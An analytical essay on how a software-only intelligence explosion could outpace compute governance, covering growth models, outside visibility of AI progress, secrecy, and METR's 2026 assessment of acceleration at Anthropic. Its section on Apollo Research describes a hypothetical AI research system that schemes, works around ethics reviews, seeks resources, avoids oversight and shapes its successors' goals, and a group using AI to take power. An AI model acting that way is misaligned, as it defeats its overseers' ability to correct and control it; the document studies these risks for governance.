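# Why a software-only intelligence explosion could outpace compute governance and outside observation

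## What a software-only intelligence explosion is and how outsiders learn of AI progress

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do that work better and faster, and progress accelerates even though the developer's stock of computer chips stays the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described the broader idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts from this argument. The software-only version adds the condition that hardware stays fixed. This matters for governance because most policy proposals in the field track or regulate chips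 and computing power, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson observe in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Tracking chips would not reveal that a developer was progressing faster without buying more of them.

### How AI software improves

Software here means every source of better AI other than more or better chips. It includes the training method, which consists of the neural network's structure and the algorithm that adjusts it, and data, which developers filter, buy or generate with other models. It also includes post-training, when developers tune the model for particular work after the main training run and surround it with prompts, tools and control code. Lastly, it includes better use of compute at run time, for instance by letting a model reason at length before it answers.

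Better software can greatly reduce the compute needed to train an AI system. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a result that Forethought uses as one of its measures of software progress. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that measures trends in AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute.

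Researchers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which makes efficiency gains comparable with hardware purchases. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, then finds methods and data that are three times as efficient and trains a second model with another 10^26. The second run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, as if the developer had tripled its chips, but an outsider counting FLOP would record the same FLOP count for both runs.

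How fast efficiency rises is very uncertain. Published estimates for the main training phase range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error bars. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to fifty, though its author warns that he might give a different number on another day.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI systems take over the research and engineering at a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

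The loops differ most in their delays. Training a new top model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Making a useful stock of chips with a better design takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought also expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have direct access to data about how their own researchers work.

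The feedback loops also differ in who has to take part. The chip technology loop depends on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and the chip production loop needs a large share of an industrial economy. Those suppliers and their governments would learn something from the requests they received. The software loop needs only the owner of existing chips and algorithms, which could be a single company.

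### The growth model

Whether the software loop speeds up or peters out depends on a race. Better AI means more research labour, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models the race with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. Call the level of software A and the research effort E. Then:

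growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software advances. The exponent λ measures how much additional simultaneous effort speeds up progress; it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. θ is a constant.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E, and folding the constants into one number k, gives:

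growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of researchers' cumulative effort. As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and stays exponential at a constant rate if r is exactly 1.

A worked case helps. The formula implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Let the first doubling take three months:

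| | r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time to a 16-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 2 | 3 months | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.7 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.5 | 3 months | 4.2 | 6 | 8.5 | 21.7 months |

The developer buys no chips in either row. If the doublings in the first row continued forever, they would take a little over ten months in total, at which point the formula returns infinity. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, because software on a given machine must have some limit.

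The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that thinking alone drives progress, so compute for experiments never limits research. Epoch AI acknowledges that if experiments need a lot of compute, and better software does not reduce that need much, the equation makes an explosion look more likely than it is. The second is that AI does all of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes this assumption by separating efficiency returns, which come from growth in effective compute, from capability returns, which come from shrinking the set of tasks that only people can do. An explosion occurs only if the smaller of the two returns exceeds 1. A developer could therefore make its models vastly cheaper to run and still get no explosion if some of the research continued to require people.

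Nobody has measured r for a fully automated AI company, because none exists, so the estimates are based on the work of human researchers in neighbouring fields. Epoch AI's best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, and give an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates for four other areas of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that a more recent analysis by Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. These figures make acceleration plausible but don't settle the question, and they come from years in which researchers also had more chips every year.

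For planning oversight, the more useful estimate is how long a software intelligence explosion might last. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulated the period after a developer gets AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able copies thinking 30 times as fast. The simulation assumes that the supply of chips stays constant and that nobody pauses for safety checks or legal review. Under those assumptions, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software alone delivers three or more years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, within one year, and about a 40% chance that it does so within four months. Unlike the simple model above, the simulation accounts for experiments by including research compute as a fixed input. Forethought calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence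 in the specific numbers.

The simulation's median assumption is that full automation immediately makes software progress eight times faster, before any feedback. If that pace held for a year, the developer would get eight years of software progress. Forethought credits software with half of recent AI progress, so this would amount to four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. An r somewhat below 1 is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, because progress would be slowing from a very high initial speed.

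### How outsiders learn of progress

People outside a frontier developer learn about its AI progress mainly through its hardware, released products, statements, employees, and inspections. A software feedback loop running on fixed hardware affects these sources very differently.

A software-only intelligence explosion by definition adds no hardware, so outsiders could not detect it from chip orders, new data centres or power connections, which only reveal additions to the stock. In practice a developer would almost certainly keep buying chips while it automated its research, and Forethought treats the assumption of constant compute as a simplification. But analysts would see purchases growing much as before and could infer a rate of progress that no longer held. The change would be in how the company used chips it already owned, for instance by shifting them from serving customers to running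 AI researchers, which is an internal decision.

Outsiders learn a good deal from released products, but only when the company chooses to release them. Chan and colleagues point out that the systems that matter most for research automation appear first in internal deployment, where only the company that made them uses them. A developer could work through several generations internally while the public went on using an older one. Public estimates of software progress also depend on releases, because analysts need a model's training compute, a measure of its capabilities and its release date. Companies often do not disclose training compute, according to the Epoch AI essay, and analysts have none of the three for an unreleased model.

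Company statements have lately become more informative. Anthropic reported, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI systems did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Outsiders could not have learned this by counting chips. But Chan and colleagues describe this voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and they find that existing mandatory frameworks either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators a company must report. The loop does not prevent companies from disclosing such information, but they can stop whenever they want, and a company pulling away from its rivals might have reasons to say less.

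Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, who would notice a sudden change in the pace of their work. Whether they tell outsiders depends on confidentiality agreements, legal protection and personal risk. Automation may also make employees a less useful source over time. Chan and colleagues worry that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. The same would apply to noticing how fast research is progressing.

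That leaves inspection by a regulator, an accredited auditor or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its staff, data or models). An inspector could look directly at the quantities in the growth model: how much of the research AI does, how the company divides its compute between experiments and AI labour, and how quickly algorithmic efficiency is rising. With the right access, an inspector could see all of these even if the loop ran on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on such indicators, along with evaluation by independent third parties. Getting access before it is needed is difficult, because inspectors can enter only where a law or a contract allows it.

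Fixed hardware by itself therefore closes only one of the five channels through which outsiders learn of AI progress. The company could close a second by not releasing new models, and a third by no longer publishing internal figures. Chan and colleagues write that substantial automation "could occur without external visibility", but that depends partly on what the company chooses to release and publish, as well as on hardware staying fixed.

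### Fast and hidden are separate claims

The claim that the loop is fast is separate from the claim that it is hidden, though the two are easily confused. The claim about speed concerns the returns to research and the size of the initial speed-up. Its evidence comes from growth models and data on past software progress, none of which bears on what outsiders can see. Whether the loop is hidden concerns the five channels, and someone could accept that it is hidden while thinking that r is well below 1.

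The speed of an intelligence explosion and its visibility to outsiders can vary independently. A developer could go through a very fast explosion while outsiders followed it through automation figures published every week, and a slow feedback loop could stay hidden for years if the developer released and disclosed nothing.

Speed and secrecy also hinder oversight in different ways. Oversight has to keep its response time short, meaning the interval from an internal advance to effective action on it, which includes measurement, disclosure, decision and enforcement. Speed shrinks the time available for all four steps, while secrecy delays the first. If an inspector visits once a year in the table's slow case, the visit falls between the second and third doublings, when software is four to eight times better than at the start and the pace is already falling. In the fast case, the sixteenfold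 gain is more than four months old by the time of the visit, so even an inspector with full access that day would learn of it months late.

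## Two accounts of acceleration hidden inside one company

Two texts from 2025 describe how a company could go through an intelligence explosion without outsiders noticing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about a company that wants to keep its progress secret. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They are more worried about a company that has no duty to tell anyone about its progress.

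### Why a company might want secrecy

The essay starts by observing that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, then asks why that might change.

Companies currently have good commercial reasons to build in public, because investors look at user growth and revenue, and a well-known product attracts recruits. Once AI systems can do AI research, a company may gain more by using its best model to develop the next one than by selling access to it. It would also need fewer recruits, and it could keep selling weaker models for income.

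The company might also keep its progress secret because of how others could react. A foreign state that stole the model could quickly catch up if it had enough chips to run it, so the company would tighten security and say less about what it had. Rivals might work harder if they learned that a competitor was pulling away. Public alarm about job losses or catastrophe might lead the government to slow the company down, shut it down or nationalise it. The government might also want secrecy, since the first country to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a huge strategic advantage, and large military projects are secretive by default.

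Whom a company hides its progress from depends on its motive. A company working with its government on national security hides its progress from the public and from foreign states, but some officials know. A company that fears nationalisation has to hide it from those officials too. The author expects that even a government project would leave some important decision-makers uninformed, but a state is in a much better position to act if some officials know than if none do. The author also concedes that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway. This weakens the national security motive, because a government gains less from secrecy if its main rival can see the project.

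### What secrecy would cost

People often object that too many employees would know. The author replies by imagining a researcher on a secret weapons project in North Korea who cannot leave the site for years and works under constant surveillance. Few organisations could impose such conditions on people without losing a lot of productivity. AI workers, by contrast, have no legal rights and cannot go home, and the company can record everything they read and write. The author therefore thinks a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, leaving few people who could leak. The author adds in a footnote that a company can record what a system does without understanding it.

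This argument is much stronger late in the process than early on. While people still do most of the research, hundreds of them know how fast it is going, and secrecy is as burdensome as ever. That burden becomes small only after AI systems have taken over most of the work. The early stages would therefore be the hardest to hide, and a warning would be most useful then, though employees might not give one. One reviewer of the essay also doubted that companies would reorganise themselves around AI workers so readily, given institutional inertia and respect for what employees want. The author grants that these points are reasonable but thinks they matter little if senior leaders are determined.

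The author estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with a main case of $10 billion to $100 billion, by holding training costs fixed and extrapolating. The range spans more than four orders of magnitude, so the main case is little more than a placeholder. Private investors have paid for projects in the main-case range. The author's examples include the Channel Tunnel, at $21 billion in current money, and the Gorgon natural gas project, at $54 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025.

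These examples show that investors will fund something this large, but not that they will do so in secret. The Channel Tunnel was a public project, and OpenAI had one of the world's best-known apps to show its investors. The author admits not having looked deeply into the examples, and suggests that a company could cover some of the cost by selling weaker models, or by selling limited access to a few industries that would pay a lot, such as quantitative finance.

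The author judges a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". That seems about right for deliberate secrecy, which requires a company to give up some of the benefits of publicity and still keep the support of its investors and staff.

In one of two objections to the essay, a commenter argued that the scenario seemed to need a sudden jump in capability, when regular acceleration was more likely. The author answered that progress can be smooth inside a company and look abrupt outside it. If the company keeps to its usual release schedule while its internal pace rises, each public model will be a bigger step than the last. The commenter replied that slow, predictable acceleration wouldn't feel abrupt, and that better models are not always more useful. But outsiders could look for those bigger steps. If a company releases its best model every six months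 while progressing at twice the old pace, each release contains a year of normal progress. Analysts would probably notice within a release or two, so the company would have to hold back its best models to hide the acceleration.

The commenter's other objection was that a small lead is not worth much if cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do, and that any sudden gains would probably go to the largest companies. If only one or two firms could manage an explosion, the commenter added, governments would know whom to watch. The author pointed out that competition had not stopped companies from investing heavily in AI. Competition may even favour secrecy. The commenter had heard that some Chinese developers prefer to stay a step or two behind because copying is far cheaper. A leader facing such rivals has a good reason not to release its best model, since they would need access to learn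 from it.

### Apollo's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues base a similar worry on ordinary business practice. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI also kept Voice Engine, which generates speech, in-house for more than a year while it studied the risks, a decision Stix and colleagues praise. None of these delays required anyone to deceive outsiders. They also fit the essay's remark that internal models are rarely much better than public ones, because six months of progress at the normal pace is a modest lead.

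The same delay would hide more if research sped up. Stix and colleagues take an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and suppose that AI systems raise this to ninefold. The time t, in years, that the company then needs for a year of progress at the old pace is given by:

9^t = 3, so t = 0.5

A six-month delay would therefore hide a full year of progress at the old pace. Stix and colleagues describe the change from threefold to ninefold improvement a year as a tripling of the rate, but two years at the old pace would also give a ninefold improvement, so progress has only doubled in speed. A real tripling would mean a 27-fold improvement each year and would compress a year's progress into four months. The calculation is quite conservative as an illustration of a runaway process, because it keeps the new pace constant even though the researchers expect each new system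 to speed up work on its successor.

Their first scenario is loss of control through the AI systems that do the research. It depends on scheming, which they define as AI systems covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, which differ from what the developers intended. In their example, a company gives a system the broad task of improving AI research. The system makes training three times cheaper, so the developers trust it with more resources and harder problems. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its objective. Working around these obstacles helps it produce results, and the developers reward the results without knowing how it got them. Over time it learns to routinely seek resources and avoid oversight. It also helps build its successors and may influence their goals. By the time anyone discovers the problem, copies of the system may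 be running throughout the company.

Every link in this chain is hypothetical. Stix and colleagues rely on the instrumental convergence hypothesis, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding interference. When they wrote, the experimental evidence consisted of what they call incompetent scheming in controlled settings. The scenario doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but fast progress would make it worse by leaving people less time to examine each system before the next one replaced it.

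In the other scenario, the AI systems do what people tell them, and the danger comes from those people. A company, a group within it or a single executive has sole use of systems that outperform human experts in areas such as persuasion, strategy and cyber operations. Power might shift to whoever controls the systems without anyone planning it, as governments come to depend on them for advice and critical operations. Or a small group might deliberately use the systems against an elected government. A traditional coup needs many people, and Stix and colleagues fear that AI systems could replace them.

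They argue that this accumulation of power could be virtually impossible to detect from outside, because a software-driven explosion needs little new hardware and so "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". That is plausible for capability growth inside the company, but less so for the economic power they also describe. Outsiders would easily notice a company that outcompeted human-run firms in sector after sector, even if they didn't know how good its best systems were.

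### Why rules about release come too late

Both scenarios can happen without the company releasing a model to customers. A scheming system gains its position by doing research inside the company, and a group seeking power can use its systems there too. If the law requires tests only before public release, a model may help build its successor before anyone has to test the original, and the company may never release the original.

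Release also brings scrutiny that internal use lacks. Outside users quickly find out what a product can do, and the company selling it has a reputation to protect. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have weaker incentives to make internal systems safe, and to face stronger pressure to loosen safeguards that get in the way of research. They note that AI researchers commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and are not offered to the public.

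The legal gap may be narrower than this suggests. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and bills, and found that "deploy" could mean more than public release in most of them. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company supplies for its own use. Colorado's AI Act defines deploying as using, though only for "high-risk" systems. Several American bills explicitly mentioned internal use. But Stix and colleagues do not recommend reading the law this broadly, and many of the texts were only proposals.

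Even a law that clearly covers internal use may require the wrong information, or require it too late. One Vermont bill would have required a deployer to submit test results one, six and twelve months after deployment. In the ninefold example, algorithmic efficiency would triple between the six-month and twelve-month submissions. The tests were also meant to show whether a system's results were reliable, not how fast the company's research was moving.

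### Concealment and non-disclosure

Separating concealment from non-disclosure makes the two texts easier to compare. Concealment means acting to stop others from finding something out, or misleading them when they ask. Non-disclosure means that nobody tells them, usually because nobody has to. A reporting duty can end non-disclosure at a company that obeys the law, but concealment is harder to deal with because somebody has to check whether the report is true.

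The best public test of these steps is the 26% automation figure that Anthropic published for August 2026.

| Step | What would keep it hidden | What Anthropic's figure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over research | Non-disclosure | The share of work they do at one company |
| The best model stays in-house | Non-disclosure | Nothing about how far it is ahead of public models |
| Chips move from customers to research | Non-disclosure | Nothing about how the company divides its chips |
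| Research accelerates | Non-disclosure | A reason to suspect it, but no measure of pace |
| Employees notice | Ordinary confidentiality, or concealment if the company tries to silence them | That some staff measure automation, but not what they would tell outsiders |
| Officials or investors ask questions | Refusal to answer where the law allows it, or concealment if the company misleads them | Nothing about what the company tells them privately |
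| An AI system schemes | Concealment by the system, from the company itself | Nothing, since work by a scheming system would count towards the 26% |
| A small group uses AI to gain power | Concealment from colleagues as well as outsiders | Nothing about who uses the systems or for what |

The first four steps are enough for an intelligence explosion, and a company could take all of them without lying. The essay's judgment of "somewhat unlikely" applies to a company that sets out to keep a secret. An explosion that outsiders miss because the company never had to report it is more likely, since it requires no plan or unusual discipline.

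Anthropic's disclosure is some evidence against the essay's account of motives. The company published the figure even though rivals might have responded by racing harder and the government might have intervened. But this was one company at an early stage. People were still closely involved in roughly three-quarters of the work, so secrecy had not yet become easy, and a company much further ahead would have more to lose by publishing. Chan and colleagues also found that voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven, which suggests that other companies' silence would not have looked strange in 2026.

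A reporting duty would help least with scheming. Scheming AI researchers would appear to be performing well, and an honest company would mistakenly report that they were. The essay's footnote about recording and understanding applies here. A company may have a complete log of what its AI researchers wrote and still not know what they were trying to do, so an outside assessor would have to examine the systems as well as the company's account of them.

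## The METR assessment of Anthropic in 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities of frontier AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the company's invitation. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic's use of its own AI was probably the main reason. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence before publication, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

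### How METR came to see the data

In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In hindsight, METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it.

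METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. That reasoning only works for a model that people outside the company can use. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case also relied substantially on unpublished internal test suites and monitoring, some of which METR had seen.

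METR saw far more for the autumn assessment. Its access list includes Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration spent a lot of time collecting data and commenting on the analysis. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's online summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

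The interviews still excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few relevant items. METR's list does not include its own tests of the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. That makes the exercise closer to an audit of a company's records than to a test of its models, and an error in the records could have carried through to the conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety work midway through the exercise, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

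METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Measuring the pace

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, so analysts can follow progress for years even as models get nearly everything right on the older tests. According to *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, an analysis of an earlier Anthropic graph, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because Anthropic adds its own benchmarks. Outsiders also can't reproduce Anthropic's scores.

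METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The newer pace divided by the older one is the acceleration factor. The later trend rises by about 29 points a year, so a factor of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15, and one year at the new pace covers almost two years at the old. METR's various estimates of the factor differ a good deal:

| What METR estimated | Acceleration factor |
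|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks, by overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

Accounts of the assessment sometimes mix up the ranges. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is a statistical result for one index, while 1.3 to 3 is the judgement of most of the METR staff on the project after seeing all the evidence, though they still disagreed among themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR attached no probability to it.

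The estimated acceleration can depend heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. Anthropic gave two versions of the trend when it published the earlier graph, which ended with its model Claude Mythos Preview. A break at Opus 4.5 raised growth from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. A break at Opus 4.6 raised it from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, because the new trend then covered little more than two months and one large jump. METR had about six more months of data, and its estimate stayed close to the lower factor. This makes it less likely that a single lucky model explains the acceleration, but the bottom of METR's range, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration.

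Including models from all developers lowers the factor to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An outsider who had only the industry-wide trend would have seen less than half of the extra speed.

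AECI also mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on less clearly defined work. But METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

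None of these estimates is evidence of a self-sustaining explosion. A steeper straight line means that progress sped up once, but in an explosion the line would keep getting steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and listed them among the reasons its estimate might be too low, but it did not claim that the pace was still accelerating.

### What the unreleased models add

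METR's graph includes three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, that all three scored higher than any model the public had seen.

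Anthropic gave a factor of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small and well within the statistical uncertainty.

The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend because their scores kept rising too fast to be explained by a single jump at Mythos. With public models alone, thezvi argues, one could still claim that Mythos was such a jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate.

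Both explanations may be partly right. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. On this reading, some of the 1.9 comes from a one-off gain, perhaps from moving to a larger family of models, and the lasting acceleration is smaller but still substantial.

The same redrawn graphs suggest that Anthropic's internal models were not always far ahead of its public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, so dprkay infers that each pair shares an underlying model. The gaps within the pairs are 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. If so, these delays were much shorter than the six months in Apollo Research's examples, and withholding models was not the main reason outsiders knew so little.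 Outsiders had many of the models but could not place them on Anthropic's scale.

Well-informed people underestimated the pace. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's doubt was sensible, because research has diminishing returns and still depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow a lot to produce such a change. thezvi was unsurprised because the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Their statements turned out to be broadly right in this case, but outsiders had no way to distinguish them from marketing.

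### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster scaling of training compute. Anthropic was using more compute than before, as Rodriguez notes, so this case does not test whether progress can accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. But someone who tracked only the growth of Anthropic's training runs would have had no reason to predict a doubling.

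Forethought estimates that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. If the old pace was 1, compute and software each contributed 0.5. If the pace is now 2 and compute still contributes 0.5, software contributes 1.5, three times as much as before. This figure is rough, and the true one could be quite different, since the half is itself an estimate. METR's finding also concerns training compute, but a company needs chips for experiments and for running its AI assistants too. Faster growth in those uses could explain some of the change, and someone who could measure the company's total chip use might be able to see it.

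METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled and the contributions simply add up, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but would not explain why it lasted. This is an argument by elimination, and a series of separate breakthroughs could also have kept the pace up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so outsiders can't tell how well METR dealt with that possibility.

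Staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not translate directly into company-wide ones.

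The polls and the index can both be roughly right. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% at its old speed. The total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, so the company as a whole works only about twice as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish is an obvious candidate for the slow part.

Researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they described "signs of life" that this might change soon. Anthropic's 26% automation figure for August is compatible with this, because the automated work may have been mostly less important tasks. The software loop had not closed, since the most important steps still depended on people. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little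 confidence in that view.

### The two versions of the August risk report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less definite in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

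METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This normally small difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy calls for further precautions at a doubling. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

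In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

The difference between the public and private versions is weak evidence of deliberate hiding. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the criticism, which a company intent on concealment probably would not have done. But the public version omitted Anthropic's own doubt, which was what readers most needed to judge how close the company was to the threshold. They probably would not have learned of that doubt without METR.

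They also found out late. METR published its review 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of normal progress in that time. METR published only a week after the assessment ended, so most of the delay came from writing the risk report and then examining the data behind it.

### The redactions

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

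According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are close to what an economist would need to estimate r, the returns to software research, at a company that was automating its work. Anthropic's data might have improved considerably on existing estimates of r, but only METR and Anthropic know what the data show.

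Even with full access, the answer was not obvious. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. This ambiguity strengthens the case for publishing the evidence, since other researchers might have interpreted it differently.

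ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

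The roadmap argument is convincing for research methods and for any breakdown that would show competitors where to focus. It is less convincing for totals, because knowing that another company's algorithmic efficiency tripled in a year would not show a rival how to triple its own. The argument also doesn't justify withholding the full report from officials who can keep it confidential. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

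Some commercial interests favour disclosure. Anthropic was preparing to go public that same month, KSL reports, and some investors would welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast as before. METR takes no payment for such work and relies on donations, which makes its judgement more credible than Anthropic's. But readers still cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion as well as METR believes.

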